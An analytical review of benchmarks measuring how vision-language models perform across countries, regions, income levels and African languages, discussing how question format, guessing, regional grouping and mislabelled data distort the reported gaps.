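*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests the same everyday facts in three ways. The first version names a place and asks for a thing, such as a food people eat there. The second names the thing and asks for the place. The third does the same but shows a picture of the thing instead of naming it. Each version has 21,782 four-option questions about 16 countries and regions. The table shows twelve models' average accuracy on some of these questions.

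| Place | Text, name the thing | Text, name the place | Picture, name the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| China | 61.9 | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| Mexico | 59.1 | 55.0 | 77.1 |
| Spain | 58.2 | 55.2 | 72.9 |
| Indonesia | 52.8 | 59.0 | 73.5 |
| Ethiopia | 43.8 | 37.5 | 64.7 |
| Algeria | 50.7 | 36.8 | 53.3 |

The gap in scores between the United States and Ethiopia is 21 points in the first version, 40 in the second and 16 in the third, although all three test the same facts. Models score higher on Algeria than on Ethiopia when they have to name the thing, but 11 points lower when they see a picture. Tan and colleagues think that pictures help because they contain extra cultural cues. These pictures may contain more cues than most, since an image generator made them from prompts that named the region, but scores on a sample of real photographs were nearly the same.

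Scores on the reversed text question may also reflect guessing. A model that does not know where people eat a dish may pick the best-known country on the list, which would raise the United States' score and lower Algeria's. Tan and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why the American score rose by 12 points between the two text versions while the Algerian score fell by 14.

Open answers remove such shortcuts but have to be graded. Awal and colleagues had five people rate model answers to the Indian questions, and the raters were more generous than the automatic grader. Because this check covered only India, it cannot show whether the grader is equally strict about every country. Bagheri Nezhad also cites a 2025 study by Kabir and colleagues in which open-ended and multiple-choice tests led to different conclusions. Open questions let a model show partial knowledge or give a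 plausible alternative, which a fixed list of options does not allow.

### Points, ratios and guessing

Even with perfect questions, the size of a gap depends on how one calculates it. Llama-3.2-Vision 11B scored 80.9% on the Americas and 74.6% on Africa in CultureVerse, a gap of 6.3 points. Its error rate was 1.33 times as high on Africa (25.4%) as on the Americas (19.1%).

The scores include lucky guesses, which alone would earn 25% on CultureVerse's four-option questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its score $p$ is then

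$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p-0.25}{0.75}.$$

After correction for guessing, Llama scores 74.5% for the Americas and 66.1% for Africa, and the gap grows to 8.4 points. With four options, the correction always widens a gap by a third. The ratio of the error rates stays at 1.33 because the correction divides both rates by 0.75.

Models rarely guess blindly. If Llama could always rule out two wrong options, it would guess correctly half the time. The same scores would then mean that it knew 61.8% of the answers about the Americas and 49.2% of those about Africa, a gap of 12.6 points, which is twice the gap in the scores.

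The choice of measure also changes which model looks fairest. The table applies the four-option correction to four models from CultureVerse. Its last column gives each model's corrected score for Africa as a percentage of its corrected score for the Americas.

| Model | Americas | Africa | Gap in points | Gap after correction | Ratio of error rates | Africa relative to Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
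| InternVL2 2B | 52.7 | 48.1 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 1.10 | 83% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 63.3 | 55.6 | 7.7 | 10.3 | 1.21 | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | 80.9 | 74.6 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 1.33 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 88.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.24 | 97% |

GPT-4o has the smallest regional gap in points but the second-worst ratio of error rates between regions. InternVL2 2B has the most even ratio, though it gets about half of all the questions wrong. LLaVA is the least even in relative knowledge. Gaps in points shrink near both ends of the scale, so they tend to be widest for models in the middle. Error rates are more useful for judging how often users in Ghana get wrong answers, and the relative score is more useful for judging how much of a weak model's knowledge carries over from one region to another.

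Correcting for guessing raises GPT-4o's gap in CultureVerse by less than a point, so guessing does not explain why its gap is so much larger in CulturalVQA, which has open answers.

### How the grouping changes the result

About 56% of the concepts behind CultureVerse's single score for the Americas are Latin American or Caribbean, so Llama's 80.9% could be an average of two quite different scores. If it got 90% on the United States and Canada, it would have got about 74% on Latin America and the Caribbean, slightly less than on Africa. If it got 85%, the other score would be about 78%. (The calculation assumes that the test questions divide between the two parts of the region in the same way as the concepts.)

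Other benchmarks also suggest that many models score lower on Latin America. In *BLEnD-Vis*, the average score over the three versions of the test was 64% for Mexico and 74% for the United States. In CulturalVQA, InternVL 1.5 scored 19 points lower on Brazil than on the United States, but GPT-4o scored higher on Brazil than on any other country.

Regional gaps in CulturalVQA depend just as much on how countries are grouped. GPT-4o's gap between North America and the "African-Islamic" zone grows from 17 to 21 points if the zone includes only its three African countries and not Iran and Turkey. Grouping Iran and Turkey with China and India gives an Asian average of 63%, slightly above the 62% for Germany, the only European country in the test. The usual ranking of Europe above Asia would not hold for GPT-4o under that grouping.

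BLEnD-Vis results differ from that ranking even without regrouping. Across its three versions, China (71%) and South Korea (68%) scored higher than Spain (62%) and Greece (59%). Assam, in India, and West Java, in Indonesia, had two of the lowest scores. West Java scored 13 points lower than the set for Indonesia as a whole, so a good national score can hide a poor regional one.

### Objects in museums

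Results for photographs of museum objects differ sharply from the usual ranking. *Polytropos* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, photographs of 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty and asked which culture each object belonged to. Another model compared its answers with the museum records. GPT-4.1-mini was right about 80% of the East Asian objects, 56% of those from the ancient Mediterranean, 55% of the European ones and 25% of those from the Americas. The table gives the percentages by type of object.

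| Region | Ceramics | Metalwork | Painting | Sculpture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 20 | 48 | 16 | 16 |
| Ancient Mediterranean | 44 | 44 | 76 | 60 |
| East Asia | 68 | 84 | 88 | none |
| Europe | 32 | 80 | 56 | 50 |

The museums list 99 of the 100 objects from the Americas as American and one as Mexican, so the 25% score is almost no evidence of how well the model knows Latin America. It is also weak evidence of how well the model knows the United States, because American craftsmen and painters often worked in European styles and the model classified objects by style. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an American object that the model labeled European Rococo. A test with pictures of baseball games or Thanksgiving dinners would have given a very different score for the United States.

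The kind of object matters almost as much within Europe, where the model recognised the culture of 80% of the metalwork but only 32% of the ceramics. A region's average therefore depends on its mix of objects. The missing East Asian sculpture does not explain the ranking, since excluding sculpture for every region would raise the Americas only to 28% and Europe to 56%. Each figure in the table is based on about 25 objects, and all come from a single model, so differences of about ten points mean little. The gap between East Asia and the Americas is far larger.

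Polytropos also shows that a model can often name an object's culture without being able to name the object. Five models described each object, an image generator turned the descriptions back into pictures, and GPT-4.1-mini then tried to name the culture shown in each new picture. It was correct for 55% to 59% of the new pictures, compared with 52% of the original photographs, and the gap between East Asia and the Americas hardly changed. But it named the particular object in only 0.5% of the new pictures, compared with 2.7% of the photographs. The descriptions preserved a culture's typical style but not the particular object, so a high score for recognising a culture may reflect only knowledge of that style.

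A related benchmark, *Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It assembled the 750 objects from which the Polytropos sample comes and asked nine models for each object's title, culture, period, origin and maker. The models named the culture correctly for 44% to 65% of the objects but got all five details right for 2% to 8%. When they named the right maker, they got at least one other detail wrong 84% of the time. One model correctly credited a dish to the Union Porcelain Works, an American factory, but called it European.

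### The critique from cultural theory

All these measurements treat culture as a set of facts with correct answers. In a May 2025 paper, Yadav and colleagues reviewed 35 papers on images and culture in VLMs and found that many made no use of the fields that have studied the subject for decades, such as semiotics (the study of signs). The art historian Erwin Panofsky, for example, distinguished between describing what a picture shows, recognising its conventional symbols, and interpreting the worldview behind them. Most benchmark questions test only the first two. A regional gap on such a test shows a gap in knowledge of names and well-known associations, and the gap in deeper understanding could be larger or smaller.

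Yadav and colleagues want people from a culture to decide what counts as a good answer about it, and datasets to record who makes and uses a thing and on what occasions. They also want tests of symbolic meaning, in which a model might choose between a caption about a white bird in flight and one about a dove that stands for peace. They argue that viewers' backgrounds and time matter too. For instance, newspaper advertisements from the 1950s could show whether a model detects cultural change.

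The paper reports no experiments, so it only asserts that current models mostly recognise what things look like but rarely identify symbolic meaning, though the pilot results of *VULCA-Bench* suggest the same. The dove is also an odd example, since the paper calls its meaning universal while arguing that meaning depends on the viewer. More importantly, people agree less on the answers to deeper questions. Even VULCA-Bench's art experts agreed less about which points of interpretation a critique covered than about its visual and technical points (0.72 against 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A test of deep understanding may therefore capture culture better but give less reliable regional scores.

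Adilazuarda and colleagues found that studies rarely define culture. A later review of 105 benchmarks (Wu and colleagues, 2025, cited by Bagheri Nezhad) found that the benchmarks concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories, and cover minorities much less.

The benchmarks' creators had already conceded some of this. Awal and colleagues write that equating cultures with countries may overlook minorities and diasporas. They also note that 44% of their questions concern rituals and traditions, and that their test, though only in English, is hard enough to reveal large differences between countries. Liu and colleagues call their use of language as a boundary between cultures a simplification and list the lack of open-ended questions as a limitation. These are reasonable defences of a first measurement, but a country's score still does not measure how well a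 model understands the cultures within it.

### Proposals from 2026

In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google (2026) tried to settle what a cultural test should measure before writing any questions. They set aside the long dispute over defining culture and adopted a working definition that covers what people make, do and think. They divided cultural competence into three abilities. Cultural sensing is noticing that a question depends on culture, such as "What is a typical breakfast dish?" Cultural scoping is working out whose culture is meant, for example when a user with an American internet address writes "flat" for an apartment. Cultural fluency is giving an accurate, varied and suitable answer.

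Nearly all regional scores so far measure only the accuracy part of fluency. A test that names the country, like the one by Yerukola and colleagues, doesn't require scoping, so a model could do well on it and still fail users in most of the world by assuming an American breakfast unless told otherwise. The framework is also limited because Dev and colleagues drew up its list of cultural topics from existing benchmarks, the social-science literature, a language model's suggestions and feedback among themselves, so the people whose cultures it covers had little say in it.

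*Cultural Authenticity* (2026) uses answers to an open survey question that asked people in nine countries which artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they consider most important. A benchmark built on such answers would not depend on Wikipedia's or GPT-4o's coverage of a culture. However, none of the nine countries is in Africa, so the survey cannot yet help with the region where the choice of concepts is most in doubt.

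Bagheri Nezhad asks researchers to combine open and closed questions, report which groups a test represents, and have communities check the test. These steps would show how much a gap depends on question format, but they would not make questions about different places equally hard.

*VULCA-Bench* comes closest to that. It applies the same five levels of understanding, the same procedure and the same quality thresholds to all eight of its artistic traditions. Because Western and Chinese art make up 82% of the collection, it also offers a balanced set with 48 works from each tradition. As evidence that the traditions are comparable, it reports that difficulty rises from level to level in nearly the same way in each, with an average correlation of 0.96. But a correlation measures only the shape of that rise, so it would be just as high if every question about Indian art were ten points harder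 than its Western counterpart.

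## Tests of the same objects and concepts photographed in different places

Researchers can avoid asking harder questions about one country than another by keeping the category the same and varying the place. If a model has to recognise a stove in a photograph from Italy and in another from Nigeria, the correct answer is the same both times. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the photographs, the objects in them or how well the label fits those objects.

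Because these tests compare the same objects and concepts across places, they cover only a narrow part of culture. A model may recognise stoves in Lagos without knowing what a family there cooks for a wedding, what the dish stands for or what people call it. The category names must also apply everywhere, so the tests leave out things that exist in only one culture.

### Dollar Street and GeoDE

Dollar Street began as a photography project to show everyday life at different income levels. The dataset contains 38,479 photographs of toothbrushes, beds, soap and other household items from homes in 63 countries. Each photograph comes with the household's country and monthly income (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023, *Bridging the Digital Divide*). The income figure is an estimate of the household's monthly consumption per adult, adjusted for local prices, and ranges from $27 to $19,671.

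Coverage is sparse for some countries, with 45 photographs from Canada compared with 4,704 from India. According to *DINOv2* (2023), the subset usually used to test image models has 16,073 photographs from 289 households in 54 countries, or about five households per country. A country's score on this subset therefore depends heavily on a few households.

For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object, including bags, stoves, fences and houses. They collected 61,940 pictures at $1.08 each, spread almost evenly over six regions. The pictures had to be new and well lit, with the object unobstructed and filling at least a quarter of the frame. Three or four countries supply most of each region's pictures. Most of the African pictures come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and most of those from the Americas come from Argentina,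 Colombia and Mexico, so the dataset cannot be used to test models on pictures from the United States. GeoDE does not record income.

Pouget and colleagues use both datasets to compare contrastive models trained on different data.

### Accuracy from 2019 to the newest models

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six object-recognition systems, five of them commercial cloud services, on Dollar Street. Each system gave its five best guesses, and annotators in the United States judged whether any matched the label. Average accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes under $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. For soap in a Nepalese home, the commercial services' guesses were mostly foods, including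 bread and cheese.

These systems predate CLIP, but CLIP has the same weakness. For each Dollar Street topic, Nwatu and colleagues used CLIP to rank all the photographs by similarity to the topic's name. If a topic had 100 photographs, they counted how many ranked in the top 100. CLIP missed 86.5% of the photographs from the poorest quarter of the dataset. For "toilet paper" it found 7.3% of the photographs in the poorest quarter, 36.7% and 69.9% in the middle two, and 86.5% in the richest. Seven of the ten countries with the worst results were African countries with low average incomes.

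On GeoDE the differences are smaller. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CLIP labelled 85.8% of the European photographs correctly, 84.4% of those from the Americas, 84.0% from West Asia, 81.9% from Southeast Asia, 79.9% from East Asia and 78.7% from Africa. The gaps were much wider for some objects. CLIP recognised over 88% of European fences but only about 60% of African and Southeast Asian ones, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% of those in East Asia. For 31 of the 40 objects, at least one region's score differed from the overall score by more than chance would explain, and this remained true of 21 objects under a stricter test. Poverty is unlikely to explain East Asia's low score, since the photographs come mainly from China, Japan and South Korea. A shortage of English captions for East Asian pictures is a more plausible explanation, but the study did not test it.

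*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compared 98 models, from early image classifiers to the largest CLIP models of the time. The best CLIP model was 17.0 percentage points more accurate on images from Europe than on images from Africa in Dollar Street, and 6.5 points more accurate in GeoDE. On Dollar Street, the gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European homes as on African ones. On GeoDE, better models had neither larger nor smaller gaps. Some of the widening on Dollar Street may be arithmetic, since models with accuracy near zero cannot have large gaps.

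Newer models have improved on average without closing the gap. Tschannen and colleagues reported that SigLIP 2 labelled 55.2% of Dollar Street photographs correctly, compared with 52.1% for a SigLIP model of the same size. They found little or no benefit when they split the results by income on Dollar Street and by region on GeoDE. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a way to predict how well models perform on unfamiliar data, includes a test on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. Better models did better on every income group but gained more on the richer homes. The sample leaves out the poorest homes, as it contains no household below $210 a month.

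*DINOv3* (2025) reports that accuracy was 23% lower for the lowest income group than for the highest. Accuracy was just over 14% lower on Africa than on Europe, down from a gap of just over 17% for its predecessor, DINOv2. The *DINOv2* paper itself had reported a gap of 25.7% under the same protocol, so comparisons between papers are risky.

The DINO models learn from pictures without captions, so English captions cannot explain their whole gap. A skewed choice of training pictures could explain it, and so could the labelled photographs that researchers use to attach names to what the models have learned.

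### Income and region

Poor homes in Dollar Street are mostly African, and no European home is in the lowest income group. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, counted the photographs in each combination:

| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
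| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |

The income groups come from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which set the protocol that most later tests follow. It defines them by dividing the natural logarithm of monthly income by three and rounding, so "low" means less than about $90 a month and "high" more than about $1,800.

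By this count, 55% of the African photographs show homes with incomes below $90 a month. By a rough calculation, that alone could produce most of the regional gap. If region made no difference and accuracy were 23% lower in the low-income group than in the other two, which is about what *DINOv3* reports, Africa would trail Europe by 0.55 × 23%, or about 13%. The actual figure is just over 14%.

The reverse assumption, that only region matters, fits badly. If it were true and Africa trailed everywhere else by 14%, the low-income group would trail the high-income group by about 7%, but it trails by 23%. This calculation is crude because the protocol averages over households and the table counts photographs. But it suggests that the apparent gap between continents on Dollar Street is largely a gap between poor homes and the rest.

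There is also more direct evidence that income matters by itself. DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the 2,221 photographs from India, and accuracy still rose with income. They concluded that both location and income affect accuracy. *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024) separates the two by grouping photographs once by household income and once by the World Bank's income class for the country, so a rich family in a poor country counts as rich in one grouping and poor in the other.

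The photographs from poor and rich homes differ in ways that have little to do with custom. Gustafson and colleagues had annotators mark how each picture differed from typical pictures of the same object. The annotators marked unusual texture in 10.2% of low-income pictures and 2.0% of high-income ones. CLIP's mistakes on pictures from low-income homes were most associated with texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting. Image resolution had almost no relation to accuracy. For models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was only weakly related to the number of training images of an object. That weak relation does not rule out the training data as a cause, because a model can be trained on thousands of pictures of sofas but hardly any from Malawi.

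GeoDE's gaps may be smaller partly because its instructions rule out dark and obstructed pictures. Its photographers also needed a camera phone and the data company's app, so few of them could have been as poor as the poorest Dollar Street families.

### Labels that do not fit the object

Using the same labels everywhere makes test results comparable only if the labels are right everywhere. Dollar Street's labels often describe an object's purpose. DeVries and colleagues noticed that "refrigerator" can mean a pot that keeps food cool, and the "toilet paper" pictures include grass, leaves and newspaper, so a model that labels the newspaper as a newspaper gets no credit.

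Gustafson and colleagues tested whether such labels reflect local usage. Their annotators disputed the labels of 2,476 pictures, 18% of those examined, and a second group from several countries then judged these pictures. People from the region where a picture was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and outsiders 46.8%. The researchers concluded that regional perceptions were not an important source of variation. This rules out one kind of bias, but the labels that locals also rejected are still wrong. Disagreement was highest for toilet paper (88%) and refrigerators (84%), and what a home uses for these purposes depends on its income.

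In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured how much the labels contribute to CLIP's gap between rich and poor households. They replaced each object's name with its function, so that "bed" became "object that provides a place to sleep", which also covers a straw mat. This narrowed the gap by a median of 6 percentage points. They also used AI models to name the object in each picture. By this measure, an average of 38% of the pictures in a topic showed something other than the object the topic was named for. That figure depends on how well the AI models recognize unusual objects, which is itself in doubt.

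GeoDE has a milder form of the problem. Its collectors received too few pictures of stoves early on, so they defined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. This made the category consistent but excluded charcoal and wood stoves, and with them the variety that makes African kitchens hard for models. With a fixed category, models therefore either get credit for missing an object's purpose, as they do when a straw mat is labeled strictly, or are not tested on the objects that differ most between poor and rich homes.

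### Universal concepts and local items

Household objects say little about customs. Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *From Local Concepts to Universals*, present GlobalRG, which fixes a concept such as "breakfast", "funeral" or "farming" instead of an object. They chose 20 concepts found in all human societies and collected three pictures of each from each of 50 countries, 3,000 in total. A model ranks the pictures by how well they match the concept's name. The researchers check whether the top pictures show the concept and how widely they are spread over the world, using the formula

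$$\text{diversity@}k = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of top pictures, $m$ is the number of cultures among them, and $p_i$ is the share from culture $i$. An even spread scores 1. This definition is lenient because it measures evenness only across the cultures that appear. For example, five pictures split three to two between two countries would score 0.97.

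For the top five pictures, all seven models scored between 92% and 98% on diversity of countries but only 66% to 74% on diversity of regions. Some clustering by region is expected, since 13 of the 50 countries are in Europe and two are in North America. No region ranked first for every concept. For "farming", CLIP mostly picked Western pictures of machines and large green fields, while CoCa, a Google model, picked pictures of people working in fields in Africa and the Middle East.

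The pictures were less varied than the scores suggest. Wherever they were taken, the breakfast pictures mostly showed eggs, sausages and toast, and the wedding pictures mostly showed white dresses. The formula counts a white wedding in Lebanon as diversity, so a higher score means that a model's pictures come from more countries, even if they show the same kind of wedding.

GlobalRG's other task uses culture-specific items instead of a fixed category. The model gets the name of an item, such as "molinillo", a Mexican whisk, and has to draw a box around it in a picture that also shows other things. The answer counts as correct if the overlap between the model's box and a human annotator's box is more than half of the area they cover together. The task has 591 pictures from 15 countries.

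The five models averaged 64.6% on North America, 47.0% on Latin America and 44.5% on Europe. The four general-purpose models scored between 19% and 28% on Southeast Asia. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that North American pictures may have dominated the training data. But the test had 26 North American pictures, all from Canada, so chance alone could shift a single model's score on them by 18 points either way. The 77 European pictures came from Poland and Russia, which are a poor stand-in for "the West", as the low European score illustrates.

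When asked to find a "bayong", a bag from the Philippines, models often drew the box around a person, which suggests that they had not learned the word. The test again depends on local names, so a model that would recognise the bag from an English description still fails. The annotators had lived in the relevant countries for at least five of the past 15 years, but most were based in English-speaking countries when they did the work.

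### Naming the country of a photograph

*Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) covered far more places by asking only one question, which country a photograph comes from. It used Country211, a dataset OpenAI built from Flickr photos with GPS coordinates, with 100 pictures for each of 211 countries and territories, including Antarctica. Many show landscapes, interiors or street scenes that even a local might struggle to place. The test measures how well models locate photos, which is at most a rough sign of cultural knowledge.

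Six generative VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, were tested in several settings. In the open setting, the model had to name the country without being given options. In the multiple-choice settings, the wrong options were either four random countries or similar ones, mostly neighbours. The table gives average accuracy in percent for some of the regions.

| Region | Open answer | Similar options | Random options |
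|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| East Asia | 43.6 | 71.6 | 83.8 |
| North America | 41.9 | 73.7 | 80.2 |
| Southeast Asia | 41.7 | 67.5 | 81.7 |
| Western Europe | 30.9 | 57.9 | 77.5 |
| Southern Africa | 20.4 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Central Africa | 11.8 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| Central America | 11.1 | 69.7 | 68.0 |

Three Asian regions match or beat North America on open answers, and Western Europe is well behind. Central Africa does badly in every setting. The gap between North America and Central Africa shrinks from 30 points with open answers to 12 points with random options.

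Scores vary much more between countries than between regions. On open answers, the models recognised 81% of the photographs from Japan, 78% from India, 67% from the United States, 56% from Kenya, 50% from the United Kingdom, 21% from Belgium and under 1% from the Central African Republic. Some low scores are artefacts. The Åland Islands, an autonomous part of Finland, score 0.2%, presumably because a model that answers "Finland" gets no credit. Such territories pull down the averages of their regions. Namibia scores exactly 0% on open answers but over 83% with either kind of multiple-choice option. The 0% is probably a processing error, because common data software reads Namibia's two-letter country code, NA, as a missing value.

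Kadiyala and colleagues asked the multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish, and average accuracy changed by less than two points. Spanish questions raised accuracy for Spain but not for Latin America, and Portuguese questions raised it for Brazil but lowered it for Portugal. In the adversarial settings, they rotated the pictures, flipped them or turned them grey. Rotating the pictures or turning them grey lowered accuracy, especially when they showed buildings, writing or clothing, but the open-weight models remained about as confident as before.

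All six models named the United States, India and Brazil too often, and they tended to misplace pictures from Africa and rural South America in either a neighbouring country or India. Naming a country too often inflates its score. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of the pictures from every country and answers India for a share $g$ of the rest. Its accuracy is then $r+(1-r)g$ on India and $r$ on other countries. With $r=30\%$ and $g=20\%$, India scores 44% and the others 30%, although the model recognises pictures from every country equally well.

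Multiple choice does not remove the effect. India is always among the options for an Indian picture, so a habit of guessing India raises accuracy on those pictures. It is rarely among the random options for other pictures, so the habit causes few errors there. When the options were similar countries, the models got only 17% of the pictures from the Central African Republic right, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options. They evidently preferred a better-known neighbour. Separating recognition from habit would also require counting how often an answer of "India" is correct, which the published accuracies by country leave out.

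Kadiyala and colleagues conclude that the models favour a few countries with many pictures online rather than the West as a whole. They inferred the number of pictures from the models' answers and did not count the training images, so the link to the data remains a hypothesis here too. But the models' errors do not easily fit a simple division between the West and the rest, since the models favour India but not Belgium.

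## Studies within Africa, Asia and Europe

A score for Africa, Asia or Europe averages over countries that models handle very differently. Several teams have therefore built benchmarks for one continent or one country, usually with local people writing the questions. These benchmarks can show how much scores vary within a continent and, when each question exists in two languages, how much the language affects the score. They cannot measure gaps between continents, because each covers only one.

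### Fifteen African languages

Earlier benchmarks covered Africa thinly. CVQA, for example, has five African languages. In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) cover 15 languages from 12 countries with about 7,500 questions. They hired native speakers living in those countries to write the questions and encouraged them to use their own photographs. Each question has four possible answers and was written in both English and the local language, then reviewed by other native speakers.

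The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly. The prompt named the country. The last column gives Gemini's results on the English questions without answer options.

| Country and language | Gemma, English | Gemma, local language | Gemini, English | Gemini, local language | Gemini, English, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
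| Kenya, Kikuyu | 58 | 45 | 88 | 85 | 49 |
| Lesotho, Sesotho | 75 | 37 | 88 | 65 | 26 |
| Uganda, Luganda | 62 | 48 | 84 | 81 | 44 |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 55 | 44 | 83 | 81 | 44 |
| Botswana, Setswana | 62 | 40 | 83 | 84 | 28 |
| Rwanda, Kinyarwanda | 68 | 58 | 82 | 83 | 37 |
| Ghana, Twi | 63 | 46 | 81 | 78 | 35 |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 62 | 49 | 81 | 82 | 26 |
| Nigeria, Igbo | 50 | 42 | 80 | 79 | 36 |
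| Eritrea, Tigrinya | 58 | 47 | 77 | 76 | 49 |
| Ethiopia, Oromo | 54 | 39 | 76 | 76 | 38 |
| Ethiopia, Amharic | 50 | 44 | 76 | 78 | 60 |
| Somalia, Somali | 56 | 41 | 68 | 66 | 26 |
| South Africa, Zulu | 60 | 40 | 67 | 62 | 40 |
| Malawi, Chichewa | 47 | 36 | 66 | 69 | 30 |
| Average | 59 | 44 | 79 | 76 | 38 |

In English, Gemini's multiple-choice scores run from 66% for Malawi to 88% for Kenya and Lesotho. With about 500 questions per language, chance could explain a five-point difference between two scores, but not a 22-point one. Scores also vary within a country. In English, Gemma scored 62% on Nigeria's Hausa set and 50% on its Igbo set, while Gemini did about equally well on all three Nigerian sets.

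Gemma lost an average of 15 points when the questions were in the local language instead of English, and Gemini lost 2.4. Most of Gemini's loss comes from Sesotho. Without it, the average loss is about one point, and Gemini did slightly better in the local language on five of the sets.

The Zulu scores look unreliable. When Tonja and colleagues left the country out of the prompt, Gemini's score on these questions rose from 67% to 89% in English and fell from 62% to 40% in Zulu. Removing the country should not improve a model's score that much, so something other than knowledge of Zulu culture probably affected the scores.

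Removing the answer options halved Gemini's average score. Without them, small open-weight models rarely answered correctly. Gemma 3n 2B scored 16% in English and under 2% in the African languages, and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B scored 14% and under 3%. GPT-4o mini graded these answers, but native speakers who checked 50 answers in each of eight languages found the same overall pattern.

A ranking of African countries by how well a model serves them also depends heavily on the answer format. Gemini's scores on the Amharic questions are among its lowest with answer options and among its highest without them, while its scores on the Hausa and Sesotho questions drop from above average to the bottom. Some of this may come from grading, since a question with one short, well-known answer is easier to mark than one with several acceptable phrasings.

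Tonja and colleagues also had the writers record the questions, because many speakers of these languages learned to read in a different one. The smaller models correctly answered only 2% to 5% of open questions asked aloud in the local languages. The Qwen models could name the language of a recording only 2% to 4% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the 15 languages. A model that cannot recognise the spoken language will fail the question even if it knows the culture.

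### Language or culture

A model may answer a written question in Igbo incorrectly because it doesn't understand Igbo or because it doesn't know the custom in the picture. To separate these causes, Tonja and colleagues ran control tests that require the language but little knowledge of African culture. In AfriXNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AfriMMLU consists of general-knowledge questions. Both tests are text-only and exist in English and in African languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in English and then in the African languages.

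| Model | AfriXNLI | AfriMMLU | Afri-MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 → 76 | 94 → 83 | 79 → 76 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 78 → 51 | 62 → 38 | 55 → 41 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 81 → 34 | 74 → 36 | 50 → 31 |

Qwen scored 34% on AfriXNLI, about what random guessing among three answers would give, so it can hardly read these languages. In the five models with control scores, changing the language lowered performance by 11 to 47 points on the control tests and by 2 to 20 points on the cultural questions. Tonja and colleagues conclude that language is the main limitation.

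Their comparison does not establish that. These losses all measure the effect of language, even on the cultural questions, so a small loss there does not show that a model knows the culture. Weak models' scores also have less room to fall on the cultural questions, where they start close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Translation alone would not solve the problem, because the models also make many errors in English. Gemini got 21% of the cultural questions wrong in English and 24% in the African languages, so it would have made most of its errors in either. Even Qwen, which can barely process the African languages, got half of the questions wrong in English, compared with 69% in the local languages. Not all the English errors come from missing cultural knowledge, since the question writers had instructions to make the questions require reasoning.

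Tonja and colleagues also compared scores language by language. Models that did well in a language on one control test tended to do well in it on the other, but neither test was a good predictor of the cultural score. The comparison covered at most 15 languages, so these weak correlations cannot rule out a link, but they are consistent with the view that the cultural questions require more than knowledge of the language.

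In Korean, a much better-resourced language, models now make few language errors. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) examined questions from Korean users, which often omit context, and rewrote them to be explicit. Of the errors that remained, 79.8% came from general reasoning, only 1.2% from language, and 19.0% from missing knowledge of Korea. In one case of missing knowledge, models identified orange bags beside a rural road as safety markers or wasp traps, although Korean drivers know that they hold sand for winter snow. Cultural errors had made up 12.7% of errors before the rewriting, and their share may have risen only because other errors became rarer.

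### Southeast Asia and Taiwan

In a test of 11 Southeast Asian countries, the gap between the best and the worst was enormous. Pranav, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Rice-VL*, collected 7,000 pictures and more than 28,000 questions. GPT-4 drafted two questions for each picture, and trained annotators wrote the others. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which was also one of the six models under test, graded each answer with the formula

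$$\text{score} = \frac{T + C + I/2}{3}$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the answer matches the expected text, $C$ is 1 if it fits the culture, and $I$ is 1 if it identifies the right country. Each is otherwise 0.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus averaged 0.82 on Thailand, 0.73 on Indonesia, 0.54 on Laos and 0.40 on Timor-Leste. All six models did worst on Timor-Leste. Pranav and colleagues attribute this to the country's limited presence in training data, though they did not measure that presence. Their explanation fits Timor-Leste well but Vietnam poorly, since four of the six models scored lower on Vietnam than on Cambodia even though the web has far more text in Vietnamese than in Khmer.

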